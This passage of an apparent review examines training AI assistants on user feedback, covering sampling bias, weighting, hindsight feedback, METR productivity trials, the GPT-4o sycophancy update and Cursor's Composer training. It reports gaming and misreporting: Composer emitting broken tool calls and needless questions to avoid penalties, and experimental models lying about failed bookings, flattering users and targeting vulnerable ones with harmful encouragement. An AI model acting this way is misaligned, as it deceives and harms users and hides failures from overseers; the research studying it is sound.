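Neither WildChat nor LMSYS, the two public collections behind much of this research, is a sample of chatbot users in general. Some people may have used WildChat's free chatbots because they could not or would not pay for ChatGPT. Many LMSYS visitors came to compare models, so they had a reason to test answers they didn't need.

Liu and colleagues found that WildChat had a higher share of feedback at every point in a conversation. The sample was very small, and the two sites offered different models and attracted different tasks, so this difference doesn't show that WildChat's visitors are more critical people.

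Researchers can use both collections to learn what forms feedback takes and to test whether a program can detect it. The collections can't show how often paying customers complain or how employees use an assistant under a company contract. They are also weak evidence about who returns. In WildChat, a whole office can share one internet address, and one person can have several. People who refused to let researchers publish their chats are missing, and they may have the most sensitive requests.

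### Weighting the people who act

If a developer knows which groups react less often, they can give each reaction from those groups more weight. The usual method is inverse propensity weighting. Let e(x) be the propensity, the probability that a user with characteristics x will act, for example by rating an answer. If y is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, the estimated share of satisfied users is

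Σ y/e(x) divided by Σ 1/e(x)

where both sums include only people who acted. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of rating therefore counts as 50 people. Here is an invented example with 1,000 users:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 500 | 500 |
| Satisfied | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of rating | 10% | 2% |
| Ratings received | 50 | 10 |
| Positive ratings | 40 | 5 |
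| Weight of each rating | 10 | 50 |

Of the 60 ratings, 45 are positive, which suggests that 75 per cent of users are satisfied. With the weights, the estimate is

(40 × 10 + 5 × 50) / (50 × 10 + 10 × 50) = 650 / 1,000 = 65 per cent

This is the true figure. The method works here because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.

That assumption often fails. Suppose satisfied occasional users rate 3.2 per cent of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.8 per cent. The group still produces 10 ratings, but now 8 are positive. The overall rating rate is the same, so the developer applies the same weights. The estimate rises to 80 per cent, and the developer can't detect the error from the ratings.

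Yu and colleagues used this kind of weighting on TikTok's surveys, dividing by each user's predicted chance of answering. After TikTok launched a system that used the survey answers, reports of videos fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent. The system apparently helped, but these figures reflect all of its parts, so they don't show that the weights recovered the opinions of people who never answered.

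For people who never act, e(x) is 0 and the weight would be 1 divided by 0. A developer may not notice, because a statistical model will often give such people a small positive probability if they resemble others who occasionally react. The developer then uses those others' opinions in place of theirs. Very small probabilities also cause problems. If e(x) is 0.1 per cent, a single rating counts as if it came from 1,000 people, and one accidental click can change the result.

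Xiu and colleagues avoided extreme weights by giving most weight to users who could plausibly have received either a helpful or an unhelpful response. This makes the estimate more stable, but it describes only those users. No such adjustment can reveal the opinions of a group that never reacts. If 30 per cent of users never react and 70 per cent of the others are satisfied, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 49 to 79 per cent.

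### Asking a random sample

The alternative to weighting is a short survey of randomly chosen users, like the one suggested earlier for interpreting regenerations. The sample should be drawn from all account holders, as Xiu and colleagues recommend, not only those active this week. Because the developer decides who gets the question, frequent users and people with strong opinions no longer select themselves. Sampling also keeps the number of questions low, and Chang and colleagues cite evidence that asking for feedback too often can make users less satisfied.

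People can still ignore the question. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users and 300 reply, of whom 240 are satisfied. That is 80 per cent of the replies, but the other 700 users could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied, so the true share for the whole sample lies between 24 and 94 per cent. Asking ten times as many people in the same way would reduce random error but would not narrow this range.

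The money would be better spent on following up with some of the people who did not reply. The developer could pick 100 of the 700 at random, offer to pay them, and perhaps get answers from 90. If half of those 90 are satisfied, the estimate for the whole sample falls from 80 to 59 per cent. Depending on how the other 10 would have answered, the figure could be anywhere from about 56 to 63 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

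An email invitation can also reach people who have stopped using the assistant, if they once had an account. To learn about people who never tried it, the developer would have to survey the general public.

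## Do immediate reactions show whether the user was well served?

A survey of randomly chosen users can show how many are satisfied, but not whether they have good reason to be. Suppose the assistant drafts the formal email to Dr Lee, and the user replies "perfect, thank you" and sends it. If the email promised the report a week too early, the user finds out when Dr Lee asks where it is, after the praise has been logged.

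Users react to an answer within seconds or minutes, but how their task turned out can take much longer to learn. Code can look right but fail once customers use it. Advice to take a job can sound wise but prove bad after six months. A student can thank the assistant for a correct solution and then be unable to solve a similar equation in an exam. A developer who trains a model on immediate reactions rewards all these answers before anyone knows the result.

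### Accepted code and finished tasks

Reactions and results are easiest to compare in programming, where researchers can time the work and test the code. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some got autocomplete suggestions, and others could ask a chatbot. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. The researchers also logged which suggestions the programmers accepted and how often they copied code from the chatbot.

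Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows the results for three models that the researchers tested in both forms:

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

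The larger CodeLlama seems to have saved programmers about a minute per task, yet they accepted, copied and liked its output least. Judging by their comments, this may be because its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code and its chatbot took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two. The delay annoyed them but didn't significantly affect their performance.

This mismatch depends on one model, and the differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlamas could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. The experiment therefore shows that ranking models by acceptance can give the wrong order, but not that it usually does. Programmers also rated chat much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either.

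Acceptance can mislead partly because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. The larger CodeLlama did better than the smaller one by this measure, in line with the time it saved, although it had done worse on acceptance.

### Developers who felt faster

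Professional developers can misjudge AI's effect on their work even after many hours of using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

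The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed AI had reduced the time by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with it. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing the output.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Less effort is a benefit in itself, so continuing to use a slower tool can be sensible. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speedup a more robust finding than the slowdown. But the developers were judging the whole experience rather than single answers, so the trial is only indirect evidence about what it means when a developer presses Tab or thanks a chatbot.

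A second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, gave a different picture. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

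METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that these figures understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed work they expected AI to help with most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

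Developers who felt faster in early 2025 were therefore wrong on average, but by 2026 that feeling was probably right. It is still unclear how much faster they had become. The median respondent to a survey published in May (METR, 2026) reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas an 18 per cent cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The survey and the second trial covered different groups, and the trial missed many of the most enthusiastic users, so the true gain could be well above 1.2. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier finding, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

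A faster developer can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. It says that individual gains had persisted by May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster. These data don't come from an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. They do point to extra work that can't be seen in the reaction of the developer who accepts the code, because a colleague reviews it and someone else may have to deal with the incident.

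### Advice that people rate highly

Bad advice is harder to detect than bad code because there is no test to run. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that after 20-minute conversations with AI, people report following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. For example, a user who asks the assistant to write every message to a partner, and sends each one unchanged, may end up saying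 things they don't mean.

The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three harms, conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

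A few conversations contained evidence that harm had already happened. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found that a user had acted against their own values in this way in about 2 in 10,000 conversations, and had adopted a distorted belief in about 5 in 10,000. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, so they might have responded favourably even if asked about the conversation weeks later.

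The study shows that conversations containing the kind of advice some users regret can still get high ratings. It doesn't prove that users preferred advice that harmed them. Most of the flagged conversations showed only a potential for harm, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

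Experiments that follow people over time give more direct evidence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most discussed personal topics with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and a control group used no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. How helpful people found the conversations statistically accounted for about half of this difference. A developer who measured perceived helpfulness would have counted the sycophantic version as a success, but the researchers conclude that it made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

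*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel better by 2.5 percentage points during conversations, but its effect on mood declined from session to session. It did not improve long-term well-being.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

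On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. During reinforcement learning, the company scores answers using several reward signals, including whether they are correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

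Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. In a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

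The thumbs ratings were explicit feedback, so this case is not direct evidence about training on edits, regenerations or follow-up messages. But OpenAI's A/B tests also cover usage patterns, which are implicit feedback, and that data evidently didn't prevent the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

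OpenAI published no figures and described its explanation as an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs signal contributed. It also didn't report what happened to people who acted on the model's advice. User feedback had helped cause the mistake, but it also helped reveal and correct it after the release, when far more people were using the model.

### Asking for feedback in hindsight

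If people rate answers too early, a developer can ask them later or show them a likely result before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose the second approach in *RLHS*, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. In simplified form, the immediate rating reflects

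Σ b(s) U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world, b(s) is how likely the user thinks it is after the conversation, and U(s) is how much the user would gain or lose if it were true. A rating in hindsight reflects

Σ P(s) U(s)

where P(s) is the probability that a simulator gives to the same state without having seen the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. In the paper's scoring, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1. A product that has the feature is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one is worth 1. If the assistant falsely says that a television is the cheapest with 8K, and the customer is 95 per cent sure it is right, the purchase seems worth

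0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

An honest assistant would say that the shop has no 8K television, and the customer would leave with nothing, an outcome worth 0. The lie therefore gets the higher immediate rating. If the simulator is told that the television lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 in hindsight, which is less than the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers in this kind of shop and to recommend restaurants and courses. A larger Llama model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In the shop, training on its immediate judgments raised satisfaction but lowered the true value of the customers' choices below zero. When the larger model was first told whether the product met the requirement, training raised both satisfaction and true value.

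The researchers then tested two of the trained models on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
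|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, and the difference appeared only when buyers learned what they had bought. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

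The method depends on a good simulation, although the simulation need not be perfect. Since the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can't raise its score by being more persuasive. But errors in the simulator still matter. If it gives a probability q that the television has 8K, it values the false claim at

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This is positive whenever q exceeds 0.5. A simulator that wrongly assigned 8K a probability of 80 per cent would value the lie at 0.6 and honesty at 0, so training would reward the lie.

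In the shop, each customer had a clear requirement and a table listed every product's features, but no such table exists for a career choice or an argument with a partner. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Even in the human study, participants read the result on a screen a moment after choosing, without ever using the television.

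### When users can judge at once

In the same study, immediate ratings of the chatbot trained in hindsight were significantly correlated with the true value of people's choices, but ratings of the other chatbot were not. Customers had the same task with both chatbots, so whether a quick reaction can be trusted depends partly on whether the assistant told the truth.

Negative reactions may also be more reliable than positive ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even though it blames thumbs ratings for part of the GPT-4o failure. People can also reject poor advice. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This tendency protects people less when bad advice comes with convincing reasons.

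In the game with abstract shapes, players' immediate comments helped a model win far more often. The players already knew which shapes were right and could see each selection. METR's developers, by contrast, could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest (correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times), but misjudged the difference AI made.

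Users can therefore judge an answer at once when they know what they want and can see whether they have it. Most requests also have a part that they can't judge until later:

| Request | What the user can judge at once | What may appear only later |
|---|---|---|
| A more formal email | Whether the tone is right | Whether Dr Lee replies |
| A small program | Whether it works on the user's example | Whether it fails on other data or is hard to maintain |
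| An explanation of an equation | Whether it seems clear | Whether the student can solve the next one alone |
| Advice on diet or money | Whether it fits the user's budget and habits | Whether it works |

A developer could reasonably train an assistant on users' quick reactions to tone, length and layout, but shouldn't treat a student's thanks for an explanation as proof that the student learned anything. Mozannar and colleagues note that their experiment did not measure whether programmers lost skills by relying on AI.

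Learning the results sooner can help users judge an assistant's answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the right answer after each question learned within a few rounds how far to rely on an AI adviser. The researchers point out that people may learn the results of financial, dietary or career advice late. For code, a developer can sometimes run tests and show users the results immediately, before asking for a reaction.

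### The costs of outcome data

Even if outcomes are better evidence, developers have a reason to use immediate reactions, because outcomes arrive slowly. Cursor can release a model and collect enough reactions for its next update within two hours. If career advice takes six months to prove good or bad, the developer will probably have replaced the model that gave it by then, and the data will be off-policy for the new one.

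Users never report many outcomes. A user whose email worked has no reason to come back and say so, and one who lost a job over bad advice may have stopped using the assistant. Even paid participants can leave gaps in the data. In METR's second trial, one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Outcomes also have many causes. Dr Lee may be on holiday and not reply, however good the email was. Suppose a better assistant raises the share of emails that get a reply from 50 to 55 per cent. To detect this reliably, a developer would need to assign users at random to the two versions and follow about 1,600 emails from each. If only one user in ten reported the result, the developer would need about 16,000 emails from each version.

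Without random assignment, even a long study can mislead. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week study in which people chose how much to use a chatbot. Heavier use was correlated with certain changes in the users, but the study couldn't show that it had caused them. The paper recommends measuring people before they start and several times afterwards.

Someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. METR measured time, but some developers in its study said their code quality or the number of tests they wrote had also differed between the two conditions. Liang's scoring treats anything spent above the cheapest suitable price as a loss, even if the customer prefers the more expensive television. A student who wants to finish homework by midnight and an AI developer who measures exam results would disagree about which answer was better.

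Well-being is even harder to define. *Position* (2026) argues that assistants should support people's longer-term functioning, because immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide to what is good for them. A developer with this aim must decide what functioning well means for millions of strangers. Sharma and colleagues warn against building a fixed set of "good" values into an assistant, because they think people have to discover their values for themselves.

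Researchers could leave more of this decision to users by asking them for their goals and checking later whether they reached them. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) measured only how good readers thought advice on self-discipline was, but it proposes that later studies record whether people complete small first steps and keep up new habits. A user who wanted to write every morning could then report how many mornings they wrote, whatever they thought of the advice on the first day.

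## What happens when the assistant shapes the behaviour that trains it?

Asking users for their goals in advance works only if the assistant does not change those goals. Someone who asks for help with the email to Dr Lee may at first want to become better at writing emails. After three months of good drafts, the same person may only want an email that is ready to send, and the assistant is then trained on the reactions of a user it has changed.

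Let yₜ be the assistant's answer in round t, and let hₜ stand for the user's habits, expectations and beliefs at that point. The user's reaction depends on both:

bₜ = f(yₜ, hₜ)

The answer, along with everything else that happens to the user (eₜ), then affects what the user is like in the next round:

hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, yₜ, eₜ)

Most of the training methods described so far treat the user's reaction, bₜ, as evidence only about the assistant's answer, yₜ. But the average reaction can improve because the answers got better, because the same users started reacting differently, or because the mix of users changed.

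### What a control group can separate

Suppose 20 per cent of answers drew complaints in January, and 12 per cent do in June, after six months with a new version. The developer also kept a random group of users on the old version. These invented figures show how often each group would complain about each version:

| Version that writes the answers | Users in January | June users who had the old version | June users who had the new version |
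|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| New | 18% | 15% | 12% |

The control group's complaint rate fell from 20 to 17 per cent with no change in the assistant, so 3 of the new version's 8 points would have come anyway, perhaps because users had learned what to ask. The remaining 5 points, the gap between the groups in June, combine the effect of better answers with the effect of changes in the users. To separate the two, the developer can put some of the new version's users back on the old version for a week. They complain 14 per cent of the time, 3 points less than the control group, so 3 of the 5 points come from how the new version changed its users and 2 from its answers.

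Those 3 points could be good or bad, because the complaint rate would be the same whether users had learned to write clearer requests or had stopped checking the drafts.

Randomised comparisons are most reliable for small changes with immediate effects. Heule and Katz describe one at Cursor in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The company tried a more expensive model for summarising long sessions, found almost no difference in the quality of its coding agent, and dropped the idea. Effects that build up over months are harder to detect. Users in the control group may leave at a different rate from those with the new version, pick up habits from colleagues who have it, or try a rival product. And a company that releases a version every five hours will release 144 in 30 days, so no single version lasts long enough to test for slow effects.

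A correctly run randomised comparison can also favour the wrong version. If one assistant gets fewer complaints because it hides its errors, the comparison will correctly show that this assistant caused the drop in complaints.

### How much do users change?

Individual users seem to change less than the averages suggest. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The average length of users' sentences, a rough measure of complexity, rose by about half across the service, but individual users' sentences became only 6 to 10 per cent more complex. Most of the rise came from new users, who wrote differently from the start.

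The number of different kinds of task and topic that individual users brought to Copilot fell by about 10 to 30 per cent between the first and last quarters of their time in the data. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a conceptual paper, offers one explanation: the assistant offers possibilities, the user settles on some, and the range shrinks. The Copilot data fit this account, but people also settle into routines with tools that never adapt to them. Averages could also hide changes if some users became more ambitious and others less so.

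*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* found that WildChat users made a steadily wider range of requests with each session but rarely tried new ways of phrasing them after their first few sessions. Their early conversations were also associated with whether they stayed. A developer who tests a new version on established users is therefore partly testing how well it suits phrasing they learned with an old one, and new users might react differently.

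Users' opinions of an assistant may change more than their habits do. In *Tailored to you*, people in every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, and felt closer to it. Because this happened in every condition, a developer could not attribute the rise to the differences between the chatbots. A company that only compared its users' first ratings with their latest ones would probably make that mistake.

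Users can also become more demanding, which would hide an improvement. Cursor reports that developers now give coding agents longer and more complex tasks, though it gives no figures alongside the claim. If users respond to a better agent by giving it harder work, complaints could stay level while the agent improves.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Cursor has built this loop into its product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company took the method it had used for Tab and applied it to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request.

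Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but the person who directs the agent is much harder to imitate. Cursor avoids that problem by using its customers. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights.
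3. It runs the updated model on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the update and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches.

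The post does not list the rewards in full, but Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measures an agent's quality in its experiments. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's project after a set time. For another, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature counts as satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report counts as dissatisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* put a pasted error message under "cannot judge". Cursor's choice is easier to defend because its agent has usually just changed the code that failed.

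In a randomised comparison on Composer 1.5, Cursor reports these changes from real-time training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the changes are relative, a dissatisfaction rate of 10 per cent would have fallen to 9.7 per cent. With Cursor's number of users, a change that small could easily be statistically reliable, but readers can't check. The figures also don't show whether the code improved. The new version was about a tenth faster, so users may have complained less because they waited less. Chai's users, similarly, chatted longer when replies came sooner. If either of the first two measures was also part of the reward, the model had been trained to improve that measure.

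### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong. Both failures are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples could never earn a negative reward. To see why this pays, suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and a discarded example counts for nothing. If the chance of success is p, the average reward for trying is

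p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.2 this is −0.6, so a broken call, worth 0, is the better choice, as it is whenever p is below 0.5. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then be worth −1, so trying could never be worse.

The second failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Questions are often useful when a request is vague, but this reward never penalised asking too many. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had not stepped in.

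Suppose users give the agent 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. It succeeds on all the easy ones and a quarter of the hard ones. The agent scores 1 for each edit that users keep, −1 for each complaint and 0 for each question it asks.

| | The agent attempts every task | The agent asks a question on the 20 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 80 |
| Edits kept | 85 | 80 |
| Share of edits kept | 85% | 100% |
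| Complaints | 15 | 0 |
| Total reward | 70 | 80 |

When the agent asks questions about the hard tasks, the share of edits kept rises to 100 per cent, the complaint rate falls to zero and the reward goes up. But users get five fewer finished pieces of work and have 20 questions to answer. The same questions would be worth asking if the answers helped the agent finish 15 of the hard tasks. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to count finished tasks per request, including requests that never led to an edit.

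Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes such tricks more likely but easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each trick in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward accurately measures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

The condition in that last claim is hard to meet. In both failures, the reward did not capture what users wanted. The needless questions probably annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't lower the reward. Cursor's staff noticed the second problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they then changed the reward. So real users can expose a trick if they can see its effects and someone at the company is monitoring the right metric. A developer who asked for a feature and got a question can see that the feature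 is missing. If the code has a hidden security hole, though, the user may keep it and thank the agent.

Cursor expects the evidence to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but in future they may return only every few hours. The company would then get less feedback, but it would be about a finished result.

### Learning which users to manipulate

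Composer's tricks wasted some of users' time. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen when some users reward answers that harm them. They call it feedback gaming when a model gets good feedback in ways that don't serve the user.

They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, retrained the model with KTO, and had it hold new conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 generated situations of four kinds:

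| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Encouragement | Support drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool fails | Good news, since the user can't see the failure | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure about doing something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
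| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work, and the model called the plan clever and told her to keep the stock records straight. Training also made Google's Gemma 2 models behave harmfully, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

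In that first experiment every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would resent a chatbot that encouraged an addiction, so the researchers mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. The chatbot's notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice.

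A simple calculation shows why this pays and why it is hard to notice. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while the others rate them 2 and 8. With 2 per cent gameable users, the average ratings are:

- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
- encouragement for gameable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

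Targeting gives the highest average, but by only 0.12 points. A company would see a small, welcome rise in satisfaction.

The model could target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it used the colour to tell them apart and learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another test, both groups began with identical messages and no distinguishing notes, so the model had to rely on what users said next. With these poorer cues, the harmful behaviour spread to users who had never rewarded it, appearing in 20 per cent of their conversations and 75 per cent of those with gameable users.

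### Fixes that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into each round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case. For bookings, it stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's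 errors. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2 per cent of users were gameable, their scores didn't differ. General tests seldom include the cues that trigger the behaviour. To detect it, a developer would have to check the model's answers to each kind of user in the training data separately.

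Written reasoning was no safeguard either. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being in the user's interest. In one case, it wrote that it had to validate a man's beliefs about methamphetamine "to keep him coming back to therapy".

The experiments involved no real users, so they show what training on such feedback can produce, not how often it happens. Some of the set-ups were also contrived, with a booking tool that always failed and simulated users who enjoyed the risks they took. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of users needs to be gameable. The result at 2 per cent supports them, provided that the model can tell which users are gameable. A chatbot that remembers its users has plenty of information for identifying them.

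The closest real case is the GPT-4o update, in which a signal based on users' ratings seems to have contributed to flattery of users in general, so it isn't evidence of targeting particular users. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on companion apps, including Chai, that were among the few known to train on user feedback. But such apps may also attract more vulnerable people, so these cases don't establish that training on feedback was the cause.

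El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study a related problem, the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. Users can also influence models, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to everyone.

### Which version of the user should count?

In Williams's experiments, the right answer was usually obvious. It is less obvious when the assistant changes what users want and they are happy with the result. A user who once hoped to write better emails may now be glad never to write one. Training on this user's current reactions rewards the assistant for writing the emails itself. Training for the original goal would make the assistant nag someone who no longer cares about it.

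Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. They write the reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where a is the assistant's action, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and θ is the user's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of what comes next is

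T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

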